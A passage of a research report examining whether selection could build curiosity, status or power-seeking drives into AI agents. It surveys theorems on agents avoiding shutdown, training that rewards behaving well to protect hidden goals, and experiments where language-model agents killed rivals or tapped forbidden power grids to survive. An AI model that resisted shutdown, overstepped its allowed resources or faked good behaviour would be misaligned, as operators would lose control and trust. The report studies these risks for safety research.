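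It is also unclear how well the room test measures curiosity. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, van Overveld and Matthysen (2013) removed the food from feeding stations and recorded which birds came back. In two summer experiments, young birds that had explored the room quickly visited the empty feeders less often than slow explorers did. A high score may therefore indicate boldness or haste, and the "slow" birds may gather more information about changes in their surroundings. In winter, personality made no difference to these visits. The trait also changes as birds grow up. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* found that its heritability fell rapidly during the first year of life.

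These field studies compare birds that explore more with birds that explore less. They cannot show whether a great tit with no tendency to explore would survive, because all the populations descend from birds that already explored. Selection may well have built in the drive long ago and now favour different strengths of it in different woods. An outer loop that tested its agents in only one of those woods would find a strength that suited that wood, but in another wood that strength might do worse than the one the search started with.

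### Is status wanted for itself?

Status is harder to classify than curiosity. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person who seems able to help them reach their goals. Power, by contrast, comes from controlling resources or being able to punish. A manager who got the job through a relative may have power over employees who do not respect him.

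A review of research across the social sciences concludes that the desire for status is fundamental. People's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. People monitor their status closely, prefer groups that give them more of it, and react strongly when it is threatened. The review found this pattern across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, and did not find that people seek status merely to satisfy the need to belong.

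Some psychologists disagree, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. These psychologists can point to evidence that wealth, power and good looks do not strongly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that none of these is the same as respect. For example, being rich gives a person no status among equally rich friends.

A motive can be universal and powerful without being a drive in the sense used here. Anderson and colleagues give two reasons to expect a widespread desire for status. Evolution may have built it in, and high-status people in every society receive attention, influence and better access to scarce resources, which would teach almost anyone to want status. Under the second explanation, seeking status is a strategy for getting these benefits. That explanation could also account for much of the evidence on well-being, since people who lose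 status usually lose the benefits too.

The persistence test is difficult to apply to status-seeking because the benefits of status rarely stop. Experimenters can't easily put a person in a society where respect brings nothing, the way they can let a rat explore an empty space repeatedly. They could let people pay for the admiration of strangers who can do nothing for them and whom they will never meet again, and see whether they keep paying after long experience. They could also look for status-seeking in children too young to have learned what status brings, as Berlyne did with exploration. Without such evidence, it is plausible that status-seeking is a drive, but the case is weaker than the one for curiosity.

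### Status and reproductive success

If natural selection built in a desire for status, people with more status should have left more descendants. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies because contraception, modern medicine and a preference for small families would obscure the relationship.

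The overall effect of status on men's reproductive success was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). This measure is close to an ordinary correlation, so status accounted for about 3.5% of the variation. The effect was 0.18 among foragers and among farmers with ploughs, 0.17 among people who grow crops in gardens and 0.29 among herders, but these differences were not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that status began to matter much only after people had farms and herds to fight over, though foragers today may differ from those of the distant past.

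The same analysis gave a figure of 0.80 for the link between rank and mating success in other male primates. On the transformed scale that von Rueden and Jaeggi used, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, or 44% of the variation. The human figure is not directly comparable because it also includes measures such as child survival. For mating success alone, the human effect was still well below 0.80, at about 0.20 in societies where men could have several wives and 0.13 where they could not.

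Most of the studies measured things that tend to bring status, such as height, strength, hunting skill and wealth, and only some measured political influence. Strong, healthy men might have more children whether or not anyone admired them. The Tsimane, who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon, provide more direct evidence. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that both prestigious men and men who could win fights had more affairs and, for their age, more children within marriage. Only prestige was associated with lower child mortality. Prestigious men also married women who had started having children earlier, which was the strongest link between status and fitness.

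Even there, the researchers measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it. Suppose men's desire for status had a correlation of 0.3 with the status they achieved, and affected their number of children in no other way. Its correlation with reproductive success would then be about 0.3 × 0.19, or 0.06. An effect this small could still spread a heritable desire over many generations, so the result is compatible with an evolved drive, but also with selection for strength and skill alone. The analysis covered only men, so it cannot explain why women seek status.

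### Why status needs rivals

Unlike curiosity, which an agent can satisfy alone, status depends on others, because one member of a group can rise in rank only if another falls. The outer loop therefore cannot select for status-seeking unless several learners share a world. They must recognise one another and remember past encounters, or reputations would not carry over from one meeting to the next. Rank must also bring some benefit, such as food that one agent can keep from another. For prestige, agents must also differ in skill and be able to help or teach those who defer to them.

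How the outer loop assigns fitness matters just as much. Suppose four agents share 12 meals equally, so each eats 3. One then acquires a drive for rank and pushes the others aside. It eats 5 meals and the others eat 2 each, with one meal lost in the struggle. Scoring agents individually favours the drive, since 5 is more than 2, but scoring the group's total selects against it, since the total has fallen from 12 to 11. Under individual scoring, the drive can spread even if every agent eats fewer than 3 meals once all four have it.

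What earns status varies from group to group. Anderson and colleagues point out that athletic ability brings respect in a sports team but much less in a team of engineers. An outer loop could therefore build in a liking for respect and leave each agent to learn what earns it. The box world had the same split between what is built in and what is learned. If the route to high rank were the same in every lifetime, a fixed habit such as attacking smaller rivals might work just as well.

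Most of the artificial searches put one agent in each world, so they could not have produced a desire for status. The simulated prey, the robot colonies and the capture-the-flag agents shared their worlds with other agents, but none of their reward functions included rank or deference. Their failure to evolve status-seeking therefore doesn't show whether it would have been useful.

### How far the analogy goes

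The animal evidence shows that an outer loop that selects only for survival and reproduction can produce learners that explore for the sake of exploring, but not how often this would happen. Rats, monkeys and children are all curious, but they share an ancestor that may already have been curious, so they are not three independent results. Data from 33 societies are useful evidence of how status works among people, but those societies all belong to one species, so they count as a single case when asking whether evolution tends to build in a desire for status.

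Computer scientists can rerun a search to see whether it gives the same result, and Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments sometimes gave different ones. Nobody can rerun evolution on Earth to find out whether curiosity also depended on chance. Human curiosity is especially poor evidence of how often evolution produces curiosity, because a species without it would be unlikely to investigate the question.

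An artificial search may also lack the conditions that shaped animal drives. Animals can die while exploring, and they compete for food that can run out. In a simulation that restarts after every fatal mistake, an agent loses little more than time by exploring, so selection might favour agents that are more curious than animals and not at all cautious. If food is plentiful and always in the same place, agents may have no reason to explore. Either result would be consistent with biologists' findings, since selection on great tits changes direction from one wood to another.

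An artificial search can also pass on what a parent has learned by copying its trained network, as the capture-the-flag experiment did. A rat does not inherit its parents' knowledge of where to find food, so every generation has to explore again. Descendants of a copied network need to explore only what has changed in their world or what their ancestors did not discover.

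## What selected drives would imply for power-seeking

An agent could come to seek power in two ways. It could work out that money, computers or influence would help it reach its goal, and pursue them as a strategy. Or an outer loop could have built in a drive to acquire such things, because agents with that drive scored better across many tasks. Most writing on power-seeking AI is about the first way, so its arguments need some adapting before they apply to the second.

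### Strategy and drive

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates. Bostrom argues that these things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples include survival, resources, information, better reasoning and keeping one's own goals unchanged.

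In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers the objection that people seek power only because evolution selected for it. He replies that an agent could want power without any evolutionary history, and that some proposed ways of training AI resemble evolution. He takes more seriously a version of the objection that says training AI systems not to seek power may not be very hard if people actively try, which nobody did during human evolution.

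Suppose an agent has to finish a calculation by Friday and can rent extra computers. The two kinds of power-seeking would differ as follows:

| | Renting as a strategy | Renting as a drive |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The agent has to see, or learn, that more computers will help it finish | The agent needs none, because having more computers is rewarding in itself |
| After the task | It gives up the computers if keeping them costs anything | It goes on renting until something satisfies the drive or the agent unlearns it |
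| New goal | It seeks whatever serves the new goal | It rents computers under the new goal too |

An agent that seeks resources only as a strategy may still seek them without limit. If its goal is to make as much profit as possible, it always has a reason to acquire more. If it also plans ahead, it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal. An agent with a drive to acquire resources but no foresight would not resist such changes. It would rent computers in full view of its operators, even on tasks where this only wasted money, so tests could reveal the drive fairly easily.

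The two can also combine. A planner that treats its drive as a goal will look for strategies to satisfy it, and if nothing satisfies it permanently, the goal is as open-ended as making profit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen such goals. An AI system that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour would behave well during training and earn high reward, which would reinforce the goal that motivated it to behave well. An outer loop that compares agents only by their scores would also keep such agents.

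### One outcome on the left, three on the right

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · 𝔼_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, and V*_R(s) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R could collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot influence. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward.

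Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a single outcome, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, and the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. All four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. The outcome on the left is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three on the right is worth 0.75. These averages are also the POWER of the two positions just past the fork. Empowerment is also higher on the right, at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, compared with 0 bits on the left.

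The advantage of the right-hand branch does not depend on this way of drawing the values. Suppose the outcomes have any four different values, say 0.9 on the left and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the right. This agent should go left, but if the 0.9 swaps places with any other value, the agent should go right. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the outcomes, 18 put the highest on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the branches connect, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

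Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, while staying in operation lets it reach many others. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future should therefore avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man position where one move leads to immediate death and the others keep thousands of futures open. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

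These theorems apply to optimal agents that fully observe a finite world. Even in such worlds, seeking POWER can be suboptimal for most goals, because POWER is an average across goals and a few that benefit greatly can raise it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

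*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theory beyond optimal agents. It shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. An outer loop appears to be retargetable. In the search over rewards for Pong, for example, changing the fitness measure changed which reward function survived.

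### How selection could store a preference for options

The theorems are about which choices are best for most goals. They do not require the agent to prefer having options, but an outer loop could produce that preference. Suppose each lifetime is one trip through the fork, the outcomes have new values each time, and fitness is the value of the outcome the agent reaches. The agent cannot see or plan past the fork, but once it takes a branch, it sees the outcomes there and picks the best one.

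Agents that go left have an average fitness of 0.5 and agents that go right have 0.75, so selection favours going right. If the branch with more exits is always on the right, a fixed habit of turning right is enough. If the branches change sides and the agent can see how many exits each has, selection favours something that tracks the number of exits, such as a reward for entering places with more of them. That reward would carry over to forks with five or ten exits.

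A planner that sees all four values before choosing averages 0.8, and it goes left in a quarter of its lifetimes. A built-in preference strong enough to send it right every time would lower its average to 0.75. As with curiosity, the drive helps the weak learner but slightly harms the strong one.

The illustration assumes that the outcomes on the right differ in value, because three routes to the same outcome are worth no more than one. It also assumes that the agent can tell them apart without losing much reward. If inspecting each one reduces the reward by 0.1 and the agent always inspects all three, going right yields only 0.45. A penalty of more than 0.25 for going right would also make left the better choice. Finally, no outcome can be reliably better than the rest. If the left one were always worth 0.8, selection would favour going left.

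The preference for going right remains under selection by a minimum standard, even though such selection could eliminate the bonus for opening an untried box. If survival requires an outcome worth at least 0.1, agents that go left die in one of every ten lifetimes, while agents that go right die in one of every thousand.

A preference for places with many exits becomes power-seeking if the extra exits belong to someone else, or if the agent avoids the off switch because shutdown has no exits. The illustration doesn't determine how strong the preference is, since the agent has no other reason to prefer either side and would behave the same with a bonus of 0.01 for the larger branch as with a bonus of 100. Selection would limit the bonus only if some tasks required the agent to give up something more valuable to get extra exits. An agent from a search without such tasks might later give up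 a great deal for options worth very little.

### Are the goals of real agents anything like random?

Developers do not choose goals at random, so a result about most reward functions may not apply to the agents they train. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that gets there might be seeking the coin or the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

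Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent faces shutdown in a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it met in training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for shutdown and another unfamiliar state produces a goal that makes staying on the better choice. The new goal fits the training behaviour just as well, because neither state appeared in training. If the agent could keep revisiting any of n unfamiliar states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training behaviour would lead it to avoid shutdown. This fraction is three quarters when n is 3, as at the fork, and 99% when n is 99.

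The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption fails for some rewards that searches have selected, such as the "chronic pain" reward of Petrowski and Gašić, which penalises every step without food and is never positive. An agent that planned with this reward, and expected the penalties to end at shutdown, would have no better option than switching itself off. Drives for novelty or control would instead give a planning agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can satisfy them only while it is running.

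Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the whole method of counting rearranged goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A person with the two values swapped would rob her, but this does not mean he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

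He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearranged goals favour going there. Either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or sensible agents will see that its states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

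Both objections are strong against the claim that an arbitrary AI system will seek power, but weaker against a selected drive. At the fork, the rearranged values belong to tasks the outer loop actually runs, not to goals the agent might have had. Labels make no difference either, because selection doesn't favor a branch whose outcomes all have the same fitness. The argument then depends on whether the tasks in a real search resemble the fork, which researchers can check.

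Thorstad also distinguishes finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and this distinction applies equally to drives. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent's drive to keep its options open could likewise be weak compared with its other motives.

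Thorstad and Tarsney both draw on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that rational agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this leads them to disempower people. Disempowering people might itself close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, because power is then useful by definition.

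Tarsney defends part of the original claim. On his account, one position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will take some risk or give something up to get there. Free information also counts as power, because an agent can ignore it and so never loses an option by having it.

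But Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what such agents will choose. With four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. If it is happy with only one outcome, it prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 there and only 1/3 in the first.

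Which of these agents an outer loop produced would depend on how it selected them. A search that keeps every agent above a minimum standard should favour the ability to rule out disasters, while one that keeps only the few highest scorers should favour the ability to make an exceptional result more likely. The resulting drives would differ, and neither would be a drive for power in general.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, which nearly any goal would make attractive. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life. By contrast, an agent with a built-in drive to acquire resources would collect small amounts of them even where it had no hope of control, because the drive does not depend on what the resources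 could achieve.

### Where curiosity leads

A curious agent has a reason to seize resources when it has learned what it can from its surroundings and needs equipment, money or access to learn more. It must also be able to plan, because a simple count bonus rewards an agent for reaching a new place but not for buying the vehicle that would take it there. The incentive also depends on the kind of curiosity. An agent that seeks information gain about a small, fixed world will run out of things to learn. An agent that seeks prediction error might keep watching a screen of static because it can't predict the next image, but if it planned ahead, it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning the screen off.

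Curiosity can also make an agent reckless. An agent rewarded for novelty earns a bonus for breaking a vase it has never seen broken. Turner and colleagues use a vase to illustrate the opposite tendency, because breaking it closes off options, so most goals favour leaving it intact, at least at first. A short-sighted agent with a count bonus, which rewards visits to rarely seen states, might press its own off switch because it has never been shut down before.

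Curiosity can compete with power-seeking, because exploring uses up time, fuel and equipment that an agent seeking power would save, and takes the agent away from positions it already controls. The two motives are compatible when knowledge gives an agent control, as when it is looking for passwords or for weaknesses in a rival's plans. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) classes resource acquisition as a form of empowerment and self-preservation as a form of both empowerment and curiosity, but this classification is based on judgement, not experiments.

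A drive for a specific resource leads to power-seeking more directly. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In worlds with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent was trained in the ordinary way, without an outer loop, but it behaved as if it wanted keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that the agent was very simple, and that systems with broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. Broader training would help if it included situations where extra keys were useless, but if extra resources were always useful, more training of the same kind would reinforce the habit.

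The effects of a drive for status depend on what earns status. The drive gives an agent a reason to be helpful if it seeks the respect of people who value help, but a reason to push others aside if doing so would raise its status.

### What empowerment does to other people

An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to interfere with others who share its world, because their unpredictable actions add noise to the channel between its own actions and what it later observes. Suppose an agent sets a switch to on or off, and a person then unpredictably flips it one time in ten. The agent's empowerment over the switch is 0.53 bits. If it locks the person out of the room, its empowerment rises to 1 bit and the person's influence over the switch falls to zero. The agent need not be hostile to do this, and it would gain nothing by locking out someone who never touched the switch.

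Power does not always involve such conflicts. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way.

The most relevant experiments concern an assistant that maximises the empowerment of the person it serves, not its own. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed the assistant in a five-by-five grid with a user and a bystander, who each walked towards goals that kept moving. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes. Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment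 with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

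The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a layout where the bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, possibly because its movements got in the user's way.

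These results count against the idea that empowerment is an especially dangerous objective. The assistant that pursued the user's goal did more harm in every row, although the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Greater ability did not always lead to more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest the empowerment assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations assumed the bystander would move at random whether or not it was frozen. An assistant that expected a frozen bystander to stay out of the way might have frozen it more often.

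The experiments do show that an agent can disempower people without pursuing anything for itself, because its objective leaves them out. For 106 layouts in which the empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained it to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the layouts and was not significantly affected in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. An outer loop could apply the same remedy by counting other agents' losses against each agent's fitness, though someone would have to decide how much weight to give each of those other agents.

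### Fading, bounding and resetting

Designers who want the benefits of a drive without its risks could let it fade. The combiner that Alet and colleagues found does this with curiosity. Fading changes what the agent is rewarded for, but it does not take away anything the agent has already acquired. The agent must also keep learning as the drive fades, or its earlier habits will remain. If an agent has come to treat the drive as its own goal, lowering the reward may not remove that goal, and an agent that plans ahead may try to prevent the change.

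Another option is to limit the total reward a drive can give. The November 2026 study *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested such a reward, which it calls homeostatic because the agent gains reward by reducing its needs, as an animal does by eating. The agent's three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, work much like those in Metoyer's later search. The agent loses reward when a need grows, so gains and losses largely cancel, as with shaping rewards. Whatever it does, the agent can gain at most the sum of its squared starting needs, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

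Such a limit should weaken the incentive to keep acquiring more. If seizing extra supplies raised an agent's chance of collecting the full 0.75 from 99% to 99.9%, its expected reward would rise by less than 0.007. Even a small penalty for seizing them would outweigh that gain. But a planner would still want a secure supply, because its needs keep growing and it loses reward whenever it fails to meet them.

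The limit did not keep agents working on the task. Metoyer gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. On DoorKey-8x8, only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned to reach the goal, against 71 of 80 without it. On KeyCorridorS3R1, 0 of 20 learned to with the action and 20 of 20 without it. In one comparison on DoorKey-8x8, agents with both the drive and the reset action did worse than agents with the task reward alone, with 1 success in 20 against 11.

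In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by solving the task while using the reset action, nearly twice the most it could earn without solving it. The agents failed because they did not learn this behaviour, not because the reward made failure the better option. Their choices stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 agents, whereas a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

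Even without a reset action, some agents on DoorKey-8x8 repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again when needs grew quickly. This satisfied one need while the others rose. None of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. No agents did it on KeyCorridorS3R1. Metoyer designed this reward by hand and makes no claim about evolved ones, but the reward that CMA-ES selected in the later study was vulnerable to the same reset action. Limiting a drive therefore limits what an agent can gain from it, but does not limit how much the drive can distract a learner that has not yet discovered the task.

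Designers can also stop agents from carrying resources from one episode to the next. Suppose an agent spends its first episode stockpiling, which lowers its fitness by 1 unit, and the stock then adds 0.3 in each later episode. Over a lifetime of ten episodes the stock adds 2.7, so selection favours stockpiling. If the stock disappears after every episode, stockpiling only lowers fitness. The agent can still keep its memory, so the outer loop can continue to favour exploration early in life. However, these agents cannot learn any task that requires building something up over several episodes.

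A reset has to cover everything of value that could persist, including files, accounts and changes to a shared environment. In *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), simulated controllers take turns steering a single body around a dish. A controller lasts up to twenty times longer near food, and when it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body at its current position and speed. Controllers receive no reward. In one world, selection produced a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area, which Shkolnikov had not intended. In another, the food sensor reversed partway through the run. A frozen controller followed the old reading and steered away from the food, while a population that was still evolving adapted.

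These controllers show that selection can exploit whatever persists, and that a tendency can outlast the conditions that made it useful, although they had habits rather than drives in the sense used here. Shkolnikov warns that agents which keep their drives and stored information across tasks could also carry over mistakes and unwanted behaviour.

Designers also have to decide how the outer loop scores a lifetime that someone interrupts. If an interrupted agent keeps only the fitness it has earned so far, selection favours agents that avoid interruption, whether or not they have a general drive to keep their options open. Leaving interrupted lifetimes out of the comparison would remove that pressure, but it would also remove the penalty for the behaviour that led people to interrupt.

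### Control in open-ended search

All these measures assume that designers know which drives to limit. They are less likely to know this in open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new kinds of agent rather than perfect one. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three things that can differ in such a search. The ideal objective is what the designers hope for, such as a safe and generally intelligent system. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards, perhaps only survival and reproduction. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

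Most machine-learning projects translate the ideal objective fairly directly into a score. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more of a guess about what will produce interesting results, so designers have less control over what emerges. Human desires show how far an agent's incentives can drift. Hunger made people seek food when it was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

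Ecoffet and colleagues think some of this drift could be good. People use reason to question their inherited desires, and much of what they value, including justice, love and intellectual work, would look inefficient if only reproduction mattered. An open-ended search might similarly produce agents with better values than its explicit incentives favor. But nobody knows how to get the good departures without the bad ones, and tight control over the search might prevent both. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to running science, where central control would slow discovery and complete openness would spread knowledge of weapons.

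*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that the objectives and behaviour of an open-ended system can change throughout its lifetime, so constraints that worked early on may stop working. A limit on the drive for one resource would have little effect once the agents sought a different one. Designers would have to keep testing what the agents seek and revise the limits accordingly.

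## Evidence from current AI systems

Developers train the language models behind most of today's AI agents without evolutionary search. They first train one large network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to train it to give answers that people prefer or that solve tasks. This second stage can act as an outer loop for learning in context, as in the Sokoban and Minesweeper experiments, but it starts from a network that has already learned from many human accounts of hunger, danger and ambition. Some researchers have built evolutionary searches around language models. Those searches are closer to the selection this report examines, but most studies of drive-like behaviour have tested ordinary language models.

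### Survival without instructions

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by eight language models in a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent uses one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, gains 50 from each food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents received these rules but no goal.

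In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
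| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six after Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence calling the agent a player in a simulation game. These counts are inferred from the published standard deviations, which fit six trials per condition. With so few trials, the drop could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). Masumori and Ikegami take it as a sign that the attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, which the game framing switched off. But the added sentence left the energy rules unchanged, and the model may have continued a different kind of story. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

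In a second test, the agents' task was to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it crossed a poison zone that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure could not expect to complete the task by going on, so turning back does not prove that it valued survival more than the task.

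The nearest thing to a drive to explore appeared in a world with two rich patches of food. Agents run by GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, but agents run by GPT-4o kept roaming. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects a persistent drive to explore. Roaming used twice as much energy as staying, but new food kept appearing, so roaming could still be worthwhile. Each agent also read its own notes from the previous three steps, and in a published example the three notes are almost identical. A model that keeps repeating its plans could keep exploring without any drive to do so.

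### Survival at people's expense

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested whether agents would harm people to stay alive. Four copies of the same model shared a world for 13 turns, and each needed 12.5 units of power to last to the end. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which gave 10 units at a time. According to the instructions, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and tapping it was a major ethical violation.

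When power was scarce, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 each. When power was plentiful, each agent started with 30 and needed nothing more. Behaviour varied widely across 11 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, while groups of agents run by Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful. Hardly any agents gave power to one another.

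Mohammadi and Yavari told each of these agents that its primary goal was to survive, so tapping the grid under scarcity could be a way of following instructions. It is harder to explain why, when power was plentiful, the Qwen agents took about 49 units each on top of the 30 they already had. A drive to acquire resources would produce this behavior, but so would caution or a failure to work out how much power was enough.

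A few lines of text also greatly changed the behaviour. Telling agents that they feel guilty after tapping the grid and connected to others after sharing power cut Qwen's total from 19.7 to 1.8 when power was plentiful, but only from 31.3 to 20.8 when it was scarce. If there was a drive for power, it was weak enough for a short instruction to override when survival was not at risk.

### Separating curiosity and power from usefulness

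Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, come closer to distinguishing drives from strategies. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One test, intrinsic power preference, has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations with no obvious task and is scored by how often the model chooses the power-seeking answer. In another, instrumental power pursuit, the model plans a task over several turns of increasing pressure. A plan scores higher if it involves gathering resources or influence, especially early and without much prompting.

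A model with a drive for power should score high on the first test, while one that seeks power only when it is useful should score high only on the second. But Huang and colleagues compare models on a single power-seeking score, the average of the two tests. That score was intermediate overall and varied widely between models.

Curiosity scores were generally lower, and they are also an average of two tests. In one, the model receives 200 ambiguous requests and scores a point each time it asks for clarification. Asking what a user means helps the user, so a high score could reflect a strategy for being helpful rather than curiosity. The other test is more relevant because its 150 questions make the model choose between exploring something unknown and preserving safety. However, the model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

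Huang and colleagues also ran three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score across five motives (curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI and flattery) by 18% to 33%. Each comparison used the same model in both modes, so training cannot have added a drive between the two runs. The models may have found more reasons for the same choices, or found strategies they would otherwise have missed.

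An earlier experiment measured something like empowerment directly. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as fire and water to make new ones. Some elements lead to many more new ones than others, with 83 for "human" and one for "alien". The researchers estimated how strongly each player's choices depended on an element's potential to lead to new ones and on how rarely the player had used it.

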